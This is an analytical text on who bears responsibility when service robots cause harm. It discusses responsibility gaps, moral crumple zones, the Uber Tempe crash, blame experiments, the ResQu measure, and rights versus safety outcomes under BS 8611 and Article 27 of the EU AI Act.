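Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem that better organisation cannot fix. Traditionally, people hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for what a machine does. But if a machine keeps learning while it works, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not predict. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that they will sometimes do harm for which nobody is responsible. In 2007, Robert Sparrow similarly argued that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, neither the programmer nor the commander can fairly be blamed, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

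The weak step is the one about prediction. People who build camera systems know that cameras sometimes misread signals, even though probably nobody could have predicted that a robot would misread that light in Tallinn that evening. Whoever let the robots cross roads relying on cameras controlled the release and could have known the kind of thing that might go wrong, which is often enough for blame if the precautions were poor. If the precautions were good, there may be nobody to blame, just as when a well-maintained lift fails.

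Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example with a service robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | A robot trips a visitor after a fault that no single engineer, planner or operator could have foreseen |
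| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to each other | A nurse cannot tell a patient why the robot took his medicine to another ward |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A city cannot say why robots crowd one pavement, because a contractor's software chooses the routes |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Engineers regard late deliveries as their problem and frightened pedestrians as someone else's |

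The first three gaps concern what happens after something goes wrong or somebody asks a question. The fourth is forward-looking and is the most useful for a company that has not yet had an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that all four gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harm for which no individual seems culpable, and artificial intelligence mainly adds more parties and more opaque decisions. A delivery robot with fixed software can therefore create the same gaps as one that learns during use.

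Some philosophers accept that no one will be culpable for some harms but deny that this is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller argue that society could accept the same from robots if their makers reduced the total risk, kept the risk to each person low, and made failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI systems.

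The objection is strongest while a technology is new. After ten million deliveries, a company has plenty of evidence about what goes wrong at kerbs, so it has little excuse for claiming that nobody knew what reasonable care would be.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) locates the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology. That may be right philosophically, but it doesn't help a passenger with a broken wrist. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that these gaps can make it hard to seek compensation, or even an apology or an explanation. Such losses don't depend on whether anyone was at fault, because a company can compensate people and explain itself, or refuse to, in either case.

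Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that when people cannot find anyone to blame, companies may take less care and the public may look for a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator is likely to be blamed for a system that the operator only partly controlled. The operator acts as a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Companies may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen without anyone intending it.

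One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

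Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time the pilots lowered the nose, as they should have, the warning came back. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

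According to Elish, part of the explanation is how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A robot supplier could create the same effect with a sentence in a manual. If the manual says that the robot will alert an operator two seconds before it needs help, and the operator needs four seconds to understand the situation, the records will show that the robot worked as specified and the operator responded too slowly.

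Operators are not always blamed for accidents with automated systems. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed commands quickly and in the wrong order, which could easily have been taken for operator error, but the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and footage shows them near it.

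Elish does not claim that the operators were blameless, and she acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. Her cases are famous, and she chose them because they fit the concept, so they show that a moral crumple zone can form but not how often it does.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but she was looking down. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, or that she was moving into the car's path.

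Uber had made it more likely that a driver's distraction would kill someone. Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe how its engineers had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and suppressed warnings because of frequent false alarms. Uber had also removed the second employee from the car, so one person had to do the monitoring that two had shared, and it did little to check that this person was watching.

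The paper assesses whether each of 17 findings from the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contributed to the death. It marks eleven as causes and one, the pedestrian's possible impairment, as a possible cause. It marks the other five, including the driver's training and the condition of the vehicle, as not contributing.

| Party | Causal findings | What they concern | Legal outcome |
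|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 6 | Monitoring of drivers; risk analysis; suppressed braking; disabled Volvo braking; removal of the second driver; safety culture | No criminal charge; private settlement with the family |
| Regulators and lawmakers | 3 | Weak federal and state oversight, and no rules specifically for self-driving cars | None |
| Safety driver | 1 | Attention to the road | Criminal conviction |
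| Pedestrian | 1 | Crossing where she should not have | None |

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, no court ruled on whether the company was liable.

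At the sentencing, the two sides disagreed about how much it mattered that Vasquez was alone in the car. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The authorities said that she had been streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers replied that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program used by Uber employees. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, an accident like this was bound to happen sooner or later.

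The six-to-one count of findings does not measure Uber's share of the blame, because Ryan Conmy and colleagues did not try to weigh the findings and the totals depend on how the investigators divided them up. If the NTSB had treated the two braking decisions as one, Uber would have had five findings. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause and listed Uber's poor procedures and oversight among the contributing causes.

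Vasquez is also an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, she did not face a confusing emergency. She had a brake pedal, knew why she was in the car, and could have looked up, so she meets the conditions of control and knowledge for at least some blame. But her case does show how far the legal consequences can depart from the list of causes. The people who disabled the automatic braking and removed the second operator also had control, and more time to think, yet none of them were charged. The problem of many hands may explain part of this, since it is much easier to prove what one driver did in a few seconds than who in a company decided what over several months.

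The paper's other finding concerns safety analysis before an accident. The paper presents a *bow-tie diagram* of the crash, a standard tool that puts a dangerous event in the middle, the threats that could lead to it on the left, and the possible harms on the right. The barriers that should prevent or reduce the harm sit between them, each with the role responsible for it. The diagram included Uber, the safety driver and the emergency services, but had no place for the regulators or the company's directors. It also had no clear place for the second safety driver, because analysts don't usually draw a barrier that no longer exists.

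Removing the second driver also moved risk from one role to another, because Vasquez took over a colleague's share of the watching and more of the legal risk. Ryan Conmy and colleagues therefore want a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, to cover every role that could contribute to a risk and to show that no role exposes another to too much of it. A hospital that gives one porter six supply robots to watch instead of three would then have to justify the change as well as record the saving.

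### From a test car to a service robot

The Tempe car was heavy and fast, and it carried a trained employee with her foot near a brake and no other duties. Service robots are mostly slower and lighter, with nobody on board. The person in charge may be watching several robots through cameras or may have a different main job, like a waiter who sends off a robot with a tray, so it would be hard to accuse them of having had "one job". The crash is therefore weak evidence of how often service robots hurt people or how a court would treat a waiter.

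The background decisions look much more familiar. A company switched off a safeguard because it interfered with normal operation, relied on a person to compensate, cut the staff to one, and did not check whether that one person could cope. Any operator of delivery or cleaning robots could do the same for similar commercial reasons.

The law affects who ends up in the crumple zone. In the Bliq taxi collision in Tallinn, it placed full responsibility on a remote operator who saw the junction only through the company's equipment. The delivery robot that ran the red light had no known operator at the time, so the nearest people were the bus driver and the passengers. Elish suggests that third parties can also absorb blame. When Google tested its self-driving cars, other drivers repeatedly hit them from behind, and the reports attributed these collisions to the human drivers. She thinks the cars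 may have driven so cautiously that people misjudged them. A pedestrian who trips over a robot that has stopped suddenly on a pavement may likewise be blamed for not looking where she was going.

With surgical robots, by contrast, the nearest human is a highly trained professional with a great deal of control. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, count these as service robots and argue that as they become more autonomous, the surgeon, the support staff and the manufacturer will increasingly share the work of operating and overseeing them, and it will become less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. They propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard trade terms that set which party is responsible at each stage of an international shipment. Such a term might state who is responsible for the robot during the seconds when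 it hands control back to the surgeon. A contract could still unfairly put all the responsibility on the surgeon, but she would know this before agreeing to operate.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Elish's cases don't show whether people blame machines less than humans, or whether newspapers simply happened to write about pilots and operators. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested this with short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. A main driver steered the car while a second driver monitored and could override, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and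 on how much the driver had caused the death. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

When only one driver made a mistake, people's blame did not differ significantly between human and machine drivers. In the first study, with 786 people in the United States, a human who wrongly swerved scored 87 and a machine scored 84. The researchers had expected that people might be harsher on machines, since earlier work by Bertram Malle and colleagues suggested that people may blame a robot more than a human for the same decision.

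The results changed when both drivers made a mistake.

| Main driver and monitor | Rating of the main driver | Rating of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

In the two mixed cars, the human scored about 20 points higher than a machine in the same role. In a second study, with 779 people, the gap was about 13 points for main drivers and about 22 for monitors. Some participants in that study rated the car and others rated its manufacturer, and the researchers pooled the answers, so the leniency seems to extend to the company. People rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a third study, with 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing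 five.

These figures support only half of Elish's metaphor. The human's blame rating stays between 73 and 78 in every car, whatever the partner, while the machine's rating falls by 11 to 15 points when a human shares the work. Sharing the work therefore seems to reduce the machine's blame without adding to the human's. The operator is still blamed the most, and companies have a bad incentive, because adding a person who nominally watches the robot could soften public reaction to its failures even if that person never prevents one.

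Awad and colleagues worry that juries would share this leniency and put too little pressure on manufacturers, and they suggest that national safety rules may work better than court cases. However, their participants read brief stories online, whereas a jury hears evidence for days. The humans in the stories also sat in the car and had full control over it. Someone who watches six robots from another city might get more sympathy, or might get less because nobody can see how hard the job is.

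In the second study, people who sat in a fully autonomous car with no way of controlling it still received ratings of about 30 to 33. A customer who ordered the meal a robot was carrying has even less control than a passenger, but some people might still blame the customer a little.

### Measuring the operator's share

Blame ratings don't measure how much a person influenced the result. One way to measure influence after a single event is to count how many other things would have had to change for the person's action to decide the outcome. If that number is N, the person's causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In the poisoned lake case, each person's dose would have been decisive if one of the others had not added poison, so N is 1 and each person's responsibility is one half.

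Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider this measure unsuitable for designing machines, because a designer needs to know a person's average influence over many future events. Their own measure starts from uncertainty. If someone who knows everything that the machine sensed, calculated and recommended can already tell what the final action will be, the human adds nothing. The more uncertainty remains, the larger the human's share:

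human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is everything the machine did. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action before Y is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The share ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose that a delivery robot at a kerb recommends either "cross" or "wait", each half the time, and a remote operator makes the final decision. The operator follows either recommendation 95% of the time. The two final actions are then equally likely, so H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

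−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

and the operator's share is about 0.29.

| How often the operator follows the robot | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The operator's share falls quickly as she overrules the robot less often. If she overrules it once in a hundred times, her share is very small, even though she officially makes the decisions. Her share also depends on how varied the work is. If the robot recommends crossing 90% of the time and she still follows it 95% of the time, H(Z) drops to about 0.58 and her share rises to 0.49.

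Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system in which a human and a machine each try to tell targets from harmless objects. When the machine was more than twice as good at this as the human, a rational human relied on it so heavily that the human share fell below 20%. Whether the human had to approve each action or could only abort it made no difference, as long as the analysis ignored time. A company that makes its operators click "confirm" before every crossing may therefore give them no more influence than a stop button would.

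The human share rose again when the human and the machine's designers weighed mistakes very differently. An operator who gives pedestrian safety more weight than the supplier built into the software will overrule even a very capable robot more often.

The measure assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time. It leaves out how long the operator has to decide, which often matters most at a kerb. It also leaves out the stakes, so overruling a robot to save a child counts the same as overruling it to save a parcel.

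More seriously, it measures how unpredictable the operator is, not how careful. An operator who ignores the robot and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum, while one who always does the opposite of what the robot recommends scores 0. An operator who checks every crossing and corrects the robot's one mistake in a hundred scores 0.08, and so does one who is half asleep and presses the wrong key once in a hundred times.

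For these reasons nobody should use the score to divide up blame or compensation after an accident. Vasquez's average influence on where the Uber car went was probably tiny, but she could still have braked that night. The score is more useful before a service starts, when it can show a company that the person it plans to rely on will hardly affect what the robots do. The formula also does not divide the machine's share, 0.71 in the first kerb example, among the engineers who wrote the software, the manager who released it and the company that decided one operator was enough.

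## Safety outcomes and rights outcomes

The Tallinn and Tempe accidents came to public attention because people got hurt. A service robot can also wrong people it never touches, for example by blocking their way or recording them, and a company that counts only injuries will miss these wrongs.

A *safety outcome* is physical harm to a person, or a near miss, which is an event that could easily have caused such harm. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes a case from October 2025 in which an Uber Eats delivery robot collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane and left the rider with a concussion and a broken collarbone. A *rights outcome* is an effect on people's privacy, access to public space, equal treatment, dignity or rights at work. If a hospital used the cameras on its supply robots to time porters' breaks, that would be a rights outcome even if no robot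 hit anyone.

Bodily safety is also a right, so safety outcomes and rights outcomes overlap in principle. Separating them is still useful because organisations tend to learn about, weigh and answer for the two differently.

### How the two kinds of outcome differ

Injuries tend to leave records outside the company. When a Starship robot knocked over an employee at Arizona State University, the police wrote a report. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*, the police report mentions that Starship wanted to offer her its insurance details and some promo codes. Property damage also leaves records. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists two robots that shattered bus shelters, and its entry, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), cites the physical damage as a reason for listing them. But when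 a pedestrian has to turn back because a robot is in the way, there is usually no record unless she complains.

Even safety records depend on who keeps them. Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics run delivery robots in Chicago under a city pilot programme. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* says that in 2025 they reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. By 8 December 2025, a residents' petition had gathered more than 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The petition attracted people who were already annoyed, and its reports may include many events that no company would call a safety incident, so the figures don't prove that the companies hid anything. In one disputed case, a man said he had tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches, while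 Serve said he "simply walked away" but later processed a claim for him.

A collision is obvious to the victim and bystanders, and often to the robot's operators, because its sensors register the impact. When a robot waits on a kerb ramp, its log may show only a normal stop, and only people who need the ramp will see a problem. Heather Tomko, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, said in *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland, Pa., Sidewalks* (Martines, 2019), "Unless you have experience with it, you don't think about it." People may never find out that a robot has recorded them. Unequal treatment can be even harder to notice, because a resident whose street the robots avoid cannot tell from home that they serve the next district.

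Engineers and regulators routinely accept some risk of injury in return for a benefit. Serve made a similar argument to Axios, saying that its robots make the streets safer by replacing two-ton cars. Rights are harder to trade for a benefit. If robots prevented ten car accidents a year, that would be an excellent safety result, but a wheelchair user would still have little reason to accept losing the use of her street.

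This difference is one of degree, though. Josh Robertson, who started the Chicago petition, told CBS News that accessibility and safety both "aren't negotiable". Simpson and Müller also count a risk as tolerable only if it is low for each person as well as in total. The law, in turn, balances some rights against benefits. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company may rely on a "legitimate interest" to film in public only if people's rights do not outweigh that interest. In *Responsible Service Robots*, van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) say the test considers whether people would reasonably expect the filming, what kind of data it collects and how it will probably affect them. They think a robot that uses cameras to empty litter bins would probably pass.

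An injured person has an obvious complaint, and insurers, employers or the police may take it up. A person whose rights are affected may not know that anything happened. In the EU, a guest recorded by a robot in someone's home can complain to a data protection authority about a company that keeps the recordings, but generally not about a host who uses the robot purely for household purposes. Workers may have a union to take up their complaints. Someone who isn't a customer but loses the use of a pavement for ten minutes may have nowhere to complain except the company's customer service.

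### The kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot was stopped on the kerb ramp on the far side. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which gives a painful jolt and can leave a wheelchair stuck halfway.

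The robot caused a near miss and denied her access at the same time. The denial of access matters separately from the near miss because, as Girma points out in *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, disabled activists had used disability law to compel American cities to build such ramps.

The university paused the robot trial less than two hours after Ackerman described the incident on Twitter. Starship's spokesman apologised and blamed a mapping error, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). He said the company meant its robots to wait behind the ramp, had corrected the map for that junction and was reviewing the others. Starship also told The Spoon, a food technology site, that footage "confirmed that Emily was able to access passage onto the sidewalk".

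That statement is compatible with Ackerman's account, since she did reach the pavement. But it covers only whether she got out of the road, not whether she could use the ramp. A company that treats the event purely as a safety matter can see from the footage that nobody was hit and end its review.

Robots had also blocked other wheelchair users in less dangerous situations. Alisa Grishman told Martines that she had once waited behind a robot on a kerb ramp for three traffic light cycles. On the day of Ackerman's crossing, Tomko could not get past a robot in the middle of a pavement, a problem that better maps of crossings would not fix. Starship did not answer Martines's question about how many access complaints it had received.

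Before it issued the permit, the city required Starship to meet with an accessibility programme and a neighbourhood organisation, because it was already worried about people with impaired mobility. Starship also had a sensible rule about where robots should wait, but nobody who needed the ramps seems to have checked that the robots followed it at each crossing.

The robots returned that Friday with amended maps, before a November meeting at which the company, the city and the accessibility programme were due to review the trial. Martines's *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* reports that a university spokesman asked people to send feedback directly to Starship, so anyone with a complaint about access had to take it to the company they were complaining about.

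### The crowded pavement in Chicago

On the morning of 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots filling the pavement. Coco told ABC7 that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, and it apologised for the inconvenience (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Nobody reported an injury, so a register of injuries would not include the incident.

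"Inconvenience" may be a fair word for what happened to the runner, who could go round the robots. A wheelchair user might have had to turn back, and a blind pedestrian might have walked into them. Whether an obstruction becomes a rights outcome seems to depend on whether people have a reasonable way past, how long it lasts, and whether it repeatedly affects the same people. By that standard, a single morning's obstruction is minor, but the same cluster every Monday would not be. A rights outcome can also arise from the behaviour of a whole fleet. In this case, each robot may have followed its route correctly, and an engineer who inspected them one at a time might have found no fault.

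### The guest in the living room

Home robots raise a different problem, because a buyer's consent to the cameras does not cover visitors. Some developers hope that language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help robots judge what is private. *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 written scenes. In one, a father is sitting in bed with his young daughter, singing along to a film, when the family robot rolls in with its camera and microphone on. The scenes varied in who was present, what kind of information was involved, and whether the robot was there from the start, came in partway through or observed from a distance.

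The researchers asked 450 people in the United States to read three scenes each and say, from the characters' point of view, what the robot should do. However sensitive the scene, people most often wanted the robot to share information only with those the information directly concerned. In the most sensitive scenes, they wanted the robot to keep no information.

Ten language models then answered the same questions. On questions with two options, six models always chose the more private one. This matched about 87% of people's answers but missed every case in which people preferred the robot not to interfere. On questions with three or more options, agreement ranged from about 36% to 53%.

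A cautious default is acceptable for a guest, since the robot knows nothing about her wishes. The models came closer to people's preferences when the researchers also gave them a participant's earlier answers as an example. That would help the owner, who can supply examples, but it could make matters worse for a guest who is more private than her host.

The models in the study date from 2025 and answered questions about written scenes. *ImmersedPrivacy*, a later test, is closer to a robot's situation because it uses simulated rooms with pictures and sound. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* reports that none of the 12 models tested chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the social context changed. Even a model with perfect judgement would not have the guest's consent, so someone at the supplier still has to decide what the robot records before it knows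 who is in the room.

### What the Brussels workshops found

In Brussels, van der Schoor and colleagues looked for problems like these at the design stage. Their four-month project, "Robots and the City", combined a review of research and law with three workshops in October 2024. They recruited 40 participants, half of them civil servants, 35% from industry and 15% academics. In the first workshop, the participants collected city problems in mobility, well-being, environment, infrastructure and governance. In the second, they explored possible robots, and in the third, they built and tested cardboard prototypes, including a help-desk assistant and a robot to inspect underground pipes.

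An accident register would capture few of the participants' concerns. They worried about surveillance, vandalism, who would be liable if a robot hurt someone, and job losses, which they thought most likely among low-skilled and older workers. They found fast-moving prototypes unpredictable and distrusted them. The civil servants saw unclear law as a barrier to using robots at all.

The legal review found a related gap in ISO 13482:2014, a safety standard for personal care robots. The standard covers snow, slopes and steps, but not crowd density or the unspoken rules people follow when sharing a pavement. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still behave like those in the Chicago cluster.

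The project is better evidence of what kinds of problems people raise than of how common or serious those problems are. The paper groups concerns by topic but does not count how many participants held each one. Its breakdown of participants has no category for disabled residents or for the cleaners and clerks whose work might change. The researchers acknowledge that some participants were less engaged than others, that some of the proposed robots already existed, and that some of the proposals broke the participants' own principles. They recommend more focused workshops with one kind of stakeholder at a time. They also found that several of the city's problems did not need a robot, and they consider deciding against one a possible result of responsible design.

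### Ethical hazard assessment under BS 8611

The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and later revised it. The guide extends a familiar engineering method, in which designers list everything that could cause injury, judge each risk and reduce it. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous workplaces, explains the 2016 edition's central terms. An *ethical harm* is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an *ethical hazard* is a potential source of such harm.

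The table applies the method to a robot like the one in Pittsburgh. The answers are invented.

| Step | Answer for a delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Identify the ethical hazard | The robot waits in kerb ramps |
| Describe the harm and who suffers it | Wheelchair users lose independence and feel unwelcome |
| Judge the risk | Robots wait at 40 ramps a day; the effect on each person is serious |
| Change the design or the service | Mark a waiting place away from every ramp |
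| Check that the change works | Wheelchair users try each crossing while robots are running |

The white paper recommends doing this early, because designers find ethical hazards much harder to remove from a finished system. It also treats worker monitoring as a matter for designers, who should ensure that data collection does not become surveillance of the robot's operators or users.

BS 8611 is voluntary, and the third step is difficult because there is no agreed scale for humiliation. The standard's definition of harm may also be too narrow to cover some rights violations. If a robot secretly records a guest and nobody ever watches the footage, her well-being may not suffer, but most people would still say the recording wronged her.

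### Fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27

The EU's AI Act starts from rights instead of well-being, and some deployers have to comply with it. Under Article 27, a deployer must assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before it first uses them. The assessment has to describe:

1. how the deployer will use the system in its work;
2. for how long and how often it will use it;
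3. which kinds of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the assessment if the facts change.

Article 27 applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, except systems for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. Orrick's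 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027.

Few service robots will fall under Article 27. A city's help-desk robot probably would if it helped decide who could receive a benefit, but not if it only translated the form. Ordinary delivery and cleaning robots are not on the Annex III list. Article 27 also does not cover a robot whose AI counts as high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine. For example, it would not require anyone to consider beforehand whether a private company's robot might block a kerb ramp in Brussels.

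Even where the duty applies, deployers may interpret it narrowly. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of these assessments despite pressure to weaken them, but worries that letting deployers refer to their existing data protection assessments could become a shortcut. A data protection assessment of a street robot would cover its cameras but might not consider where it parks.

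### One owner or two

Someone has to answer for how a robot deployment affects people, no matter which organisation that person works for. This *outcome owner* could be responsible for both safety and rights, or the organisation could appoint a separate owner for each.

It makes sense for one owner to be responsible for both safety and rights outcomes because the same decision often affects both. Extra cameras may help a robot detect a white cane and help investigators reconstruct a fall, but they also record more passers-by. With separate owners, one could demand the cameras, the other could object, and neither could settle the matter. Each owner may also leave a problem to the other. For example, the safety owner can see a robot blocking a kerb ramp as an access problem, while the rights owner sees it as a traffic danger.

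People who favour two owners fear that a person responsible for rights will neglect them when also given measurable targets. Injuries, claims and late deliveries are counted, but nobody records it when a pedestrian starts avoiding a street without complaining. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer strongly rewards the easily measured part of a job, effort can shift away from the rest. One remedy they considered was to put the hard-to-measure tasks into a separate job, much like the one a rights owner would have.

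A deployer can measure some rights outcomes, such as how many crossings have ramps that stay clear or how long it stores footage of strangers. This weakens the case for two owners, but the case still holds because the measurements cover only problems that somebody has already thought of.

If separate owners for safety and rights disagree, someone has to decide between them, and that person then owns the trade-off. Splitting the job therefore moves the single owner up a level, perhaps to a director who knows less about the robots. The split still has an advantage, because two owners have to argue in front of somebody, whereas a single owner can drop a rights concern without anyone else hearing about it.

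An organisation can get this advantage without dividing ownership. EU data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them, reports to top management and may not hold another post that involves deciding how they use personal data. The organisation remains responsible for compliance. A robot deployer could similarly have one outcome owner and a separate rights adviser, whose objections go on record and reach the board. It could also forbid the owner to trade away some rights, for instance by ruling that no robot may wait on a kerb ramp, however much this delays a delivery.

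Having one owner with an adviser seems better than having two owners, provided the deployer also changes what it rewards. If the owner's bonus depends only on injuries and delivery times, the adviser's objections will probably go unanswered.

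## Which organisation and which person should own the outcome

The person who owns an outcome has to work for an organisation, and several may be involved. A robot meal delivery on a university campus can involve a robot company, a food platform, a restaurant, the university, and the employers of the people the robot passes. After an injury, each of them can point to something it did not control.

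### The Arizona parking attendant

The collision at Arizona State University after which Starship offered promo codes has led to a lawsuit. On 22 September 2023 Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at a garage on the Tempe campus. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), which draws on court records, a Starship robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed and knocked her down as she tried to walk behind it. 404 Media, citing the police report, wrote that the robot reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) quotes her lawyers as saying she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment.

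Perez is suing for negligence and strict product liability. Her complaint is against Starship and an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship blames Perez's own negligence, her pre-existing injuries and a third party, as Carey reports in *Can You Believe It?* (2026).

Starship built and ran the robots. The university hosted them on its campus and was also Perez's employer. News accounts mention no claim against the university, probably because of workers' compensation law. In Arizona, as in most US states, injured employees receive compensation regardless of fault but usually can't sue their employer. If the robot had knocked down a visiting parent, the parent could have tried to sue the university as host. The list of defendants therefore depends partly on who employs the victim, and it is a poor guide to who could have prevented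 the fall.

The university could have kept robots away from garage entrances, where cars, robots and attendants share a small space. But organisations that host robots sometimes hand over the investigations from which they could learn about such places. 404 Media reported that universities' police forces had instructions to contact Starship immediately after any incident, so that the company could "lead" the investigation.

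The food platform can also face legal claims. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue both Uber and the robot company after a robot allegedly hit him.

### Five candidates

The table compares four kinds of organisation that could own the outcome. It also includes a named executive, who would have to work for one of them.

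| Candidate | What it controls | What it knows | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Hardware, software and updates at every site | How the robots fail in general, but little about any one place | Redesign, recalls and, with good insurance, large claims |
| Deployer | Whether to use robots at all, and where, when and for what | Its own service and the complaints about it, but little about the software | Extra staff, slower routes and compensation, from the service's income |
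| Operating contractor | Daily running and staffing | Near misses, usually before anyone else | Training and staff, within its fee |
| Host site or city | Access to its floors or pavements | The place and the people who use it | Signs, barriers and better ramps |
| Named executive | Whatever her employer has delegated to her | Whatever reaches her desk | The employer's money, up to her spending limit |

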